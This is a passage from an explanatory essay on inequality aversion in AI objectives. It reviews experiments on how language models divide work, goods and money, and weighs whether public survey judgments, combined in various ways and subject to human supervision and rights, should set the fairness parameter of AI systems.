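People affected by a system can also be its judges. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, study a system that divides goods among participants and would normally maximise their total utility. Participants also report how much they dislike being behind others or ahead of them, using the Fehr-Schmidt model. The system then maximises the total after subtracting these dislikes. For two participants, the objective becomes

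total utility − (a + b) × gap

where a is the worse-off participant's dislike of being behind and b is the better-off participant's dislike of being ahead. Applied to the two policies, this gives 10 − 8(a + b) for X and 9 − (a + b) for Y, so the choice switches to Y when a + b exceeds one seventh. If a and b are both 0.1, a unit for the worse-off participant counts 1.5 times as much as one for the better-off participant, whatever the size of the gap. Adding 5 to everyone's utility makes no difference, because the gap stays the same, but adding 5 to one participant's utility still could.

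Shirali and colleagues prove that the loss in total utility grows at most in proportion to the participants' inequality aversion and doesn't depend on the number of participants. The gain by the participants' own standard can be many times larger than this loss. But in the worst case, one participant's utility can shrink by a factor that grows with the number of participants. The results are theoretical, and no actual participants reported their aversion. Since higher reported aversion gives the worse-off participant more of the goods, people who expect to be worse off would have reason to exaggerate it.

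## How language models distribute benefits when asked

A language model that divides work, money or medical care between people follows some rule, even if no designer chose one. To find this rule, researchers give models the kinds of tasks that economists give to people. The results seem to conflict, but the tasks put models in different roles. Models accept severe inequality when they assign work, often fail to divide goods equally, and split money more evenly than people do in economic games. None of these tasks measures ε or κ.

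### Assigning work

The Social Welfare Function benchmark in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a language model the mayor of a small town with 12 workers. The workers are smaller language models of varying ability, and the tasks are mathematics problems and research questions. The mayor assigns one task at a time, for about 100 rounds, and each assignment pays the worker a commission whether or not the answer is right. The mayor's instructions are to "allocate work opportunities fairly and efficiently". After every round, the mayor sees the return, which is the number of correct answers per unit of computing cost, and the Gini coefficient of the workers' task counts, which is 0 when all workers have the same number of tasks. The score is the return multiplied by fairness, which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient.

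The table shows four of the 20 models and three simple rules that Shi and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Who assigns the tasks | Fairness | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (highest score of any model) | 0.59 | 54 | 30.1 |
| Kimi K2 (most equal model) | 0.64 | 48 | 28.5 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS (highest return of any model) | 0.45 | 69 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning effort (lowest score) | 0.42 | 44 | 18.0 |
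| Random choice | 0.82 | 34 | 27.6 |
| Always the worker with the fewest tasks | 0.96 | 39 | 36.5 |
| One of the workers with the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122 | 31.2 |

All the models date from March to September 2025. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of them have a strong utilitarian orientation, meaning they put total output ahead of equality. Every model distributed tasks less equally than random choice did, but it is less clear that the models were pursuing output. The simple rule that favoured productive workers had a return 1.8 times that of the best model. GPT-5 was less than half as fair as the rule that picked the worker with the fewest tasks, and its return was only 14 percent higher.

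Part of the inequality came from models misjudging the workers. As mayor, each model saw the workers' scores on standard tests at the start, and many models kept relying on those scores after later results contradicted them. The number of tasks Grok 4 gave each worker had a correlation of 0.88 with the initial scores and only 0.26 with actual returns. Choosing workers at random scored higher than 15 of the 20 models.

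Small changes to the prompt affected how equally the models distributed tasks. When Shi and colleagues limited the mayor's reasoning to one sentence, eight of nine models distributed tasks less equally. In their detailed results, the return rose for five models and fell for four, although they interpreted the change as a stronger utilitarian preference. Hunyuan's fairness fell from 0.45 to 0.26 and its return from 69 to 47. Promising a reward for equality, or threatening a penalty for inequality, raised fairness by an average of 0.08 across ten models and usually lowered the return. Under the threat, Claude Sonnet 4's fairness rose from 0.48 to 0.70 and its return fell from 72 to 53. Appeals to moral norms raised fairness by only 0.02 to 0.03.

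One can't calculate ε from these figures, because the workers' benefit is the commission, and giving more tasks to the best workers raises the town's output but not the workers' combined earnings. The mayor therefore trades equality among workers against output that goes to no particular person. Nobody appears to have rerun the benchmark on models from 2026.

### Composing a division or picking one

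Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to find the fairest way to divide a few indivisible goods. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The ten problems came from a 2007 experiment with people, and each model answered each problem 100 times. In one problem, three people value three goods as follows, and there are also 5 units of money to hand out:

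| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

If each person gets the good with their own number and Person 2 gets the money, everyone ends up with 45. In the original experiment, 55 percent of people proposed this allocation. GPT-4o proposed it in 8 percent of its answers, Gemini in 2 percent, and the other two models never did.

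Dividing equally gives each person 45, for a total of 135. The largest possible total is 140, but it requires giving both Good 1 and Good 3 to Person 3 and leaving Person 1 with at most the money. A judge with even slight inequality aversion, an ε of about 0.1, would prefer the equal division. So either the models had an ε close to zero or they failed to find the equal division.

There is good evidence that language models often failed to find the division that minimises inequality. According to Hosseini and Khanna, the models' explanations describe handing out goods one at a time to whoever values them highly, and contain mistakes such as comparing numbers wrongly. Even when the prompt told GPT-4o to care about minimising inequality, its division did so only about 17 percent of the time, and the other models did worse.

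Hosseini and Khanna gave the models a menu of four or five divisions, mostly the ones people had proposed most often, so the models did not have to search for one themselves. GPT-4o now chose the perfectly equal division more than 60 percent of the time in each of five problems, and Claude did so more than 70 percent of the time in four of them. Gemini and Llama almost never chose it, and Gemini usually picked the division with the largest total. For GPT-4o and Claude, the menu choices therefore suggest the opposite attitude to inequality from the divisions they composed themselves. Menu choices are better evidence of how a model ranks distributions, although telling the models how many people had favoured each option changed their most frequent choices.

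When the models did compose a fair division, it was more often *envy-free* than equal. A division is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share. In the example, the division that gives each person a benefit of 45 fails this test, because Person 3 would rather have Good 1, which they value at 50. Giving the money to Person 3 instead makes the division envy-free, with benefits of 45, 40 and 50. Avoiding envy can therefore require inequality, and a model that aims for envy-free divisions may look tolerant of inequality when judged by the gaps between people's benefits.

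*Fair Like Us?*, a follow-up by Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), tested newer models, including GPT-5.6-Terra. Each model answered the same questions as 150 people, playing one of four pirates dividing ten items and judging its own share. Of a set of shares that met various standards of fairness short of envy-freeness, people who saw the whole division accepted 86 percent, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 percent. Most models were also stricter than people, but they accepted envy-free shares more readily than people did.

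Han and colleagues read the reasoning of three models and found that the wording of the question affected which standard the models applied. When asked whether a share was acceptable, the models usually compared it with an equal fraction of the total or with the other pirates' shares, but they mostly considered only their own payoff when asked whether to swap shares.

### Playing for a payoff

*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve study by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), tested ten models that anyone can download, including Mistral Small, Phi 4, Gemma 3 and Llama 4. The models played a *dictator game*, in which one player offers the other a share of a pot. If the other player refuses, the first keeps everything, so a player who cares only about money should offer nothing. Most models offered close to half, but Gemma 3 always offered nothing and Llama 4 Maverick usually offered little.

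Cook and colleagues then estimated the two Fehr-Schmidt parameters, which measure how much a player dislikes being behind (a) and being ahead (b). Their estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.3 for a and from 1.5 to 3.7 for b, excluding Gemma 3, whose answers never varied, and Maverick. A review of human experiments estimates both at 0.4 to 0.5. Cook and colleagues conclude that the models are notably more averse to inequality than people are.

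The offers don't support a conclusion that strong. Anyone with a b above 0.5 does best by giving half, so an even split can't distinguish a b of 0.6 from one of 3. Estimates above 0.5 depend on how tightly the offers cluster around half, which also depends on a third parameter for random variation. For Phi 4, the published estimates are a b of 1.48, an a of 1.82 and a random component of 0.31. In the study's formula, a b of 0.81, an a of 0.24 and a random component of 0.10 predict exactly the same offers. Comparing the offers themselves is more reliable. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) found that versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people did in the dictator game.

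The even splits also depend on how the prompt frames the task. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 44 percent when prompted to play as the first player, but recommended about 1 percent when prompted to advise that player. When Cook and colleagues described the same game as a currency trade, offers generally moved towards zero.

Generous offers may not express a concern for equality. Phi 4 justified one offer by noting that people commonly accept 40 to 50 percent, although it would have lost nothing if the offer had been refused. It seems to have drawn on what it had learned about the *ultimatum game*, in which a refusal leaves both players with nothing. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) studied that game and found that models' apparently altruistic offers reflected the risk of rejection. This finding also complicates the result in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large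 Language Models* (2025), which used the ultimatum game to estimate a Gemma model's aversion to being ahead (b) at 0.54 and to being behind (a) at 0.45, whereas people usually dislike being behind more than being ahead.

The most recent estimates show almost no inequality aversion. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) gave Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 three games about shared resources and 15 choice tests, ten established and five new. They estimated how much weight each model gave to its own payoff, the other player's payoff, the gap between the two, and the environment. Without instructions about what to value, the models gave the gap a weight close to zero in both the tests and the games. They valued the other player's money about as much as their own in the tests, much as someone who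 cares only about the total would, but gave the other player's money almost no weight in the games.

Instructions moved the models' average weight on the gap in the games across almost the entire scale from −1 to 1. The weight was 0.98 when the models were prompted to care only about reducing the gap, and −0.99 when they were prompted to care only about widening it. An estimate of a model's inequality aversion therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the model.

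### Why the results are compatible

The same model could assign most of the work to a few people, prefer an envy-free division of goods and offer half of a pot. As mayor, the model has no payoff of its own, so disliking being ahead of or behind others gives it no reason to spread the work. When dividing goods among people who value them differently, a planner can care about envy without caring about the gap in benefits. It is unknown whether any single model behaves in all three ways, because the three main studies tested almost entirely different models.

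*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on choices closer to real policy. The models received 208 cases about patients with rare diseases, each with two defensible options. They strongly favoured distributing resources equally over giving priority to those in greatest need. They favoured fairness most when a committee made the decision, and shifted towards the patient's welfare when clinicians did. Equal resources may not produce equal health, because a sicker patient may need more to reach the same level. In the British health-budget experiment, equal resources corresponded to an ε of 1, well below the median of 3.2.

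In *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divided the social budgets of Spain and Germany. They gave less to pensions than a left-leaning planner would be expected to. The study attributes this to the greater attention that housing and youth unemployment get in public debate. If so, the allocations reflect how prominent each topic is in the training text, and anyone who fitted a welfare function to them would be misreading that prominence as priority.

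### What an estimate of ε could show

No published study appears to have asked language models leaky-transfer questions and calculated ε from the answers. The closest is *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), which includes dictator games where the recipient gets either a quarter of a unit or four units for each unit given up. An adjustment to a model's internal activity that made it more generous in the ordinary game also made it more generous in both of these versions, but the study was not designed to measure inequality aversion.

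Games like these could provide an estimate. Suppose one person has 100 units and another has none. An impartial judge with an Atkinson function would transfer these amounts:

| ε | Transferred when a quarter arrives | Transferred when four times as much arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 80 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 67 | 33 |
| Infinite (worst-off only) | 80 | 20 |

If the model has the 100 units, self-interest lowers both amounts. Asking about two strangers is simpler, and most of Capozza and Srinivasan's participants answered that version.

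A model can answer thousands of closely spaced questions, so researchers could avoid the wide intervals for ε that short questionnaires produce. They could repeat the questions at other incomes to see whether ratios or absolute gaps matter, and compare leaky transfers with choices between societies, two methods that gave very different values of ε in Finland. They could also ask about both income and life satisfaction. If ε stayed much the same across wordings and roles, it would usefully summarize how the model answers such questions, but the evidence so far suggests that ε would vary.

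Even a stable ε would not reveal the objective that training gave the model. Standard preference training ranks responses by something close to a Borda count, which no ε reproduces. A model trained that way could still answer Okun's question as a judge with an ε of 1 would, because its training text includes economists' discussions of the problem or because raters liked such answers. The estimate also might not predict what the model does when it schedules work or ranks patients. Abels and colleagues found that preferences estimated from choice tests consistently underpredicted how much money the models kept for themselves in games. To find out whether an elicited ε governs a model's decisions, researchers would have to estimate it from one set of allocations and test it on others. In the test allocations, the benefits to each person should be known and the prompt shouldn't mention fairness.

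## Whether elicited judgments should set an AI objective

Suppose a survey had produced a single, stable value of ε. A developer who wanted to build it into an AI system's objective would still need an argument with four premises:

1. An AI system that affects many people has to weigh their benefits against each other, and no technical fact determines the weights.
2. The public's judgments have authority over the weights, or are at least evidence about what they should be.
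3. When people disagree, there is a defensible way to combine their judgments.
4. Judgments about taxes or health programmes carry over to the decisions an AI system makes.

### Whether the system needs weights

Kasy (2024), in *The Political Economy of AI*, observes that an AI system maximises one measurable quantity, while the people it affects want different things. Nearly every such system therefore makes some people better off and others worse off. Judging whether the result is an improvement requires weighing the gains against the losses, and more data or computing power won't determine the weights.

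*Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) argues that before an AI system can learn the weights from people, someone must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Different decisions lead to different behaviour, so a developer who has the system learn the weights is still making an ethical choice.

Some AI systems may not need weights. An assistant could do what its user asks and leave laws, taxes and prices to protect everyone else. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call a system that pursues its operator's goals *directly aligned*, and one that pursues society's goals *socially aligned*. They warn that a directly aligned system can harm outsiders, as when a social network increases political polarisation by maximising engagement. In Baum's example, a driverless car that drives faster saves its passengers time but uses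 more energy and creates more pollution for everyone else. The car also needs a default speed for passengers who never choose one.

Someone has to weigh the passengers' time against the pollution, but a speed limit or a fuel tax could do that without building a social welfare function into the car. The case for building one into an AI system is most convincing when the system divides something scarce, such as donor hearts. An assistant that helps one person write a letter has little need for an inequality aversion parameter.

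### Whether the public's judgments count

Baum describes two reasons for consulting the public. One is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, so developers have no right to impose their own ethics. The other is that many people together are likely to find a better answer than one person. These reasons conflict, because anyone who claims the public's answer is better needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the public.

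Many people can also share an unjust view. The Moral Machine experiment collected over 40 million judgments about how driverless cars should distribute harm. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* reports that people preferred to protect the young over the old, and those of high social status over those of low status. *Position* (2026), a paper on what AI should be aligned to, notes that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms in the past and distinguishes the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces. Schokkaert and Tarroux likewise hold that majority support doesn't make a view of justice acceptable.

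They nevertheless see a role for public opinion in *reflective equilibrium*, Rawls's method of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. Philosophers usually start from their own judgments. Schokkaert and Tarroux point out that these may be badly biased if the philosopher is a white, highly educated man in the top tenth of incomes, and suggest including other people's judgments. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, similarly argue that the Moral Machine's results can't directly set policy but that policymakers shouldn't disregard them.

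Judgments about inequality can conflict. For example, most respondents might tolerate a leak that implies an ε of 1, but also accept the principle that cutting a richer person's income and raising a poorer person's by the same percentage is always an improvement, provided the richer person doesn't end up with less than the poorer one. This principle holds for every such pair of incomes only if ε is at least 2. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium, Algorithmic Bioethics and Complex Ethics* concedes that it isn't clear how to decide whether to modify the principle or the judgment about the case. Two careful groups could therefore start from the same survey and settle on different values of ε.

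Democratic legitimacy is a good reason to let citizens or their representatives choose the inequality aversion parameter ε, perhaps after seeing survey results, but it gives no authority to a value that a developer copies from a journal article. A democrat might argue that people are entitled to decide even if they decide badly. Schokkaert and Tarroux add that, in practice, anyone who considers the majority mistaken still has to persuade enough citizens before a policy can go ahead. Kasy argues for democratic control of AI objectives through public debate and binding collective decisions, especially by the people a system affects. Answering a survey involves neither, and most of the people whose answers produced the published values of ε did not know that a developer might use them.

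### How to combine answers that disagree

Suppose three judges consider a transfer from one person to another with half the income. They tolerate leaks of 0, 50 and about 97 percent, so their values of ε are 0, 1 and 5, and their equity weights are 1, 2 and 32. The "average judge" depends on which of these numbers one averages:

| What the analyst combines | Resulting ε |
|---|---|
| Average of the tolerated leaks | 0.97 |
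| Average of the ε values | 2 |
| Average of the equity weights | 3.5 |
| Median of any of the three | 1 |

The median avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the judges' ε values. The median judge also always sides with the majority if the better of two options changes only once as ε rises.

The median's weakness is that it ignores how much is at stake for each judge. In the discussion of AI training, policy X gave two groups rewards of 9 and 1, policy Y gave them 5 and 4, and X was better if ε was below 0.26. If the three judges now have ε values of 0, 0.2 and 5, the median is 0.2 and X wins. But measured by the equally distributed equivalent, the two judges who prefer X do so by only 0.5 and 0.1, while the third prefers Y by 3.2, so averaging the three judges' equivalents would choose Y. However, averaging rewards exaggeration, since a judge with an ε of 1 could more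 than double their influence on this choice by claiming an ε of 5.

Cooper and colleagues faced the same choice when they combined their participants' judgments about life satisfaction. The median doesn't reflect the strength of people's preferences. The mean does, but it depends on the reference distribution they used to put everyone on a common scale. They leave the choice to further research and ethical discussion. Schokkaert and Tarroux also warn against simply taking the average, median or majority answer, because nobody has established when that leads to good outcomes.

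Another option is to keep the judges' values separate. An analyst can report that two of the three judges prefer X and how strongly each would object to losing, so that whoever makes the decision can see the disagreement. Treating the spread as uncertainty about one true value, as with repeated measurements of a person's height, would be misleading because the judges may hold different values.

Some apparent disagreements about values are about facts. Schokkaert and Tarroux describe a study in which East Germans wanted more redistribution of wages than West Germans did. The two groups considered the same amount of inequality justified, but East Germans believed actual wages were more unequal. An analyst who averaged their demands for redistribution would include mistakes about wages that better information could correct.

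The individual values also have to be accurate before anyone combines them. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about who should receive donor kidneys, found that participants varied a good deal in how they reached their decisions. It concludes that a combined model can't represent a population if the models of individual members are wrong. This is a serious problem for ε because many people reject the axioms behind it.

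Someone must also decide whom to ask. Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15 and that future generations can't answer a survey. According to *Position*, the preferences that count in chatbot training are those that happened to be sampled within annotation budgets.

It is also unclear what to do with respondents who give more weight to the rich, as about a third of the participants in the American income experiment did. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, wants social welfare functions to express the variety of people's actual preferences, and he acknowledges that some people want more inequality. Other economists leave out people's feelings about each other so that nobody's share depends on someone else's malice. A developer who excludes these respondents overrides part of the public on moral grounds, but including them lowers the priority that poor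 people receive. Publishing the estimated inequality aversion with and without these respondents would at least show how much the decision changes it.

### From taxes and health programmes to machines

Almost all estimates of ε come from questions about what a government should do. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked instead what a helper should do for two people who want different things. American participants played a hotel manager who can serve only one kind of drink to two guests. In one of the 20 choices, the guests' enjoyment was 5 and 8 for the first drink, 4 and 11 for the second, 12 and 2 for the third, and 3 and 4 for the fourth. The first drink is best for the less satisfied guest, the second has the highest total enjoyment, the third gives one guest the most, and the fourth is the most equal.

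The worst-off-only rule, which computer scientists call *maximin*, fitted participants' choices better than the other three rules did. This was also true when a robot manager served the drinks, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to apply judgments about human decision-makers to machines. However, each version of the study had only about 35 participants.

It doesn't follow that people want robots to consider only the worst-off, because an Atkinson judge with any ε above about 1.5 prefers enjoyment levels of 5 and 8 to levels of 4 and 11, as maximin does. Distinguishing that judge from someone who follows maximin would require more extreme choices, such as 5 and 5 against 4 and 80, where the Atkinson judge picks 5 and 5 only if ε is above about 4.1. Gates and colleagues deliberately left out such extremes and recommend testing them. They also used only two guests and positive numbers,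 and they supplied the enjoyment levels, so participants never had to judge whether one guest's 5 equals the other's.

In a further experiment, participants served two or three drinks in a row. Serving the drink with 5 and 8 twice gives totals of 10 and 16. Serving the drink with 4 and 11 and then the one with 12 and 2 gives totals of 16 and 13. The second sequence is better for the guest with the lower total, even though each of its drinks alone is worse for the less satisfied guest than the drink with 5 and 8. Maximin fitted participants' choices best when Gates and colleagues applied it to the totals. If a system that serves the same people every day applied a high ε to each decision separately, it could not take turns between them in this way.

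Judgments also change with the kind of benefit. Gates and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment by Yaari and Bar-Hillel in which people divided fruit between two recipients. When the recipients needed the fruit for a vitamin, 82 percent chose the division best for the worse-off recipient. When the recipients merely liked the fruit, 28 percent did, and 35 percent chose the largest total. A value of ε from a health survey may therefore be far too high for a system that recommends films.

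Judgments also depend on the judge's position. When Gates and colleagues told participants in the drink experiment that they were one of the two guests, without saying which, their choices moved towards the highest total, compared with those of outsiders who had nothing to gain. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) instead compared people behind the veil with people who knew their own position. In its five studies, with 2,508 participants, those behind the veil more often chose principles for an AI that put the worst-off first, and more often stood by them on reflection. Both findings, though seemingly opposed, would make sense if outsiders care most about the worst-off, people behind the veil somewhat less, and people who know their position least. A developer who wants to use such judgments has to decide which position is the right one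 for judging an AI.

Automated systems also often distribute chances, which surveys about guaranteed outcomes don't cover. Schokkaert and Tarroux review an experiment in which a single ticket would win $10 for one of two poor Kenyan households. A computer had allocated ten of the 20 tickets at random, and participants allocated the rest. If the computer had given one household six tickets and the other four, most participants evened out the totals at ten each. But if they then learned that the winning ticket was among their own ten, they tended to switch to giving each household five. An AI system that constantly receives new information would need a rule for whether to follow the earlier judgment or the later one. Knowing ε for the final amounts doesn't help, because one household always ends up with $10 and the other with nothing.

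### Caution and human supervision

Cooper and colleagues found that most participants in their survey were more cautious with other people's lives than with their own, so they recommend that AI systems that decide for others, especially for large populations, take a more precautionary stance.

The strength of this recommendation depends on why people were cautious. If they were unsure what others want, an AI system that has asked everyone would have less reason for caution. If they overestimated small probabilities, a system that copied their caution would copy that error. Cooper and colleagues accept that a system's advice would change drastically depending on whether it treats caution as a bias or a valid preference. Caution can also do harm. In one of their questions, the cautious answer leaves everyone in a life with low pay and frequent loneliness, even if only one person in a thousand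 would end up worse off under the alternative. Their findings support caution as a starting point when a system has little information about the people it affects, but don't establish how much caution a developer should build in.

They also conclude that any system that needs such weights should not operate without human supervision, "certainly not at the present time, and perhaps never". They compare this to transport planning, where simulations have long supported planners without replacing them. If a system makes thousands of small allocations a day, nobody has time to review each one. Supervisors could still review the rule and its overall results, much as participants in the heart-transplant study compared whole policies, and stop the system when the results look wrong.

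### Rights and procedures

One argument for supervision is that some things shouldn't depend on a calculation at all. Cooper and colleagues give human rights as an example and call for guardrails that a system can't violate for the sake of a larger total. A high ε can't replace these guardrails, because the protection it gives weakens as more people stand to gain, whereas a right holds regardless of the number.

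Manski takes up a distinction from Atkinson and Stiglitz's 1980 textbook on public economics. Treating similar people equally can be a consequence of maximising welfare, a separate value to balance against welfare, or a restriction on the means that a policy may use. A social welfare function can accommodate the first two, but the third has to be a limit on what the AI system may do. A function of final incomes also cannot express a concern for procedures. Schokkaert and Tarroux report that most citizens seem to care about the shape of the tax schedule independently of the incomes it produces.

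Limits of this kind still leave hard choices. Suppose a treatment cures 80 percent of patients in one group and 40 percent in another of the same size, and there is only enough for half of all patients. Treating half of each group cures 40 percent of the first and 20 percent of the second. To cure the same share of both, a hospital would have to treat a third of the first group and two thirds of the second, which cures about 27 percent of each. Manski uses this kind of case to show that equal treatment and equal outcomes are often incompatible, so someone has to decide which to protect. People's absolute rules can also conflict. Baum imagines one person who would never allow excessive pollution and another who would never restrict how people drive. A system can't follow both rules, so someone still has to weigh them against each other.

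### Alternatives to one fixed number

A developer could use a range of values for ε and let the system act only when the same option is best at every value in the range. Korinek and Balwit propose something similar for social preferences in general. AI systems would follow the rankings on which society largely agrees and leave the rest to governance. With a range from 0.5 to 3, the system could choose policy Y over X without consulting anyone. If the range included both the Dutch median of 5.36 and the English median of 10.95, the system would have to refer the choice between the two bowel-screening reminders to a person, because the better reminder changes at an ε of 8. The wider the range, the less the system can decide by itself, and someone still has to set the ends of the range. A driverless car can't wait for an answer, so it would need a default.

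Using a different value of the parameter ε for each domain fits the evidence better than using a single value. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that people behind a veil of ignorance would probably choose different principles for different forms of AI, just as we hold individuals, companies and states to different principles. But domain-specific values are hard to apply to systems that affect more than one domain. A system that allocates home care affects both health and income, so whoever classifies it would in effect choose its ε. A general-purpose assistant may move between several domains in one conversation.

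Legislators could set the rule instead. They are accountable to voters, can combine a parameter with legal rights, and can change it if the results are bad. But their choices may reflect the greater political influence of people with high incomes, which is one explanation for the very low ε that economists infer from the American tax schedule. Kasy argues for democratic control at many levels of society, not only through national elections. For example, a board that includes recipients may have a better claim to choose the rule for a food charity's allocation system than a parliament that has never discussed it.

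Deliberation with feedback would let people revise their judgments before anyone uses them. The kidney study found that discussion uncovers parts of people's moral reasoning that surveys often miss, and it suggests combining interviews with citizens' assemblies. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, see AI-assisted deliberation as a tool for discovering what a group could agree on. They also emphasise that the context of a decision shapes people's preferences. This means that whoever designs the feedback can steer the result. An organiser could test for this by giving several groups the same question with different explanations and comparing their answers. Baum also warns that groups can fall into groupthink and favour their own members.

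An agency can combine these alternatives. A transplant authority could take a range of values for ε from surveys about health, then ask a panel of patients, doctors and other citizens to narrow it after seeing simulations of how many people would live or die under each value. An accountable body could then adopt the rule, together with limits that no gain in total years of life may override, and reopen the question if actual results differ from the simulations. Even if the panel never agrees on an ε, it could still agree on which of two policies to use.
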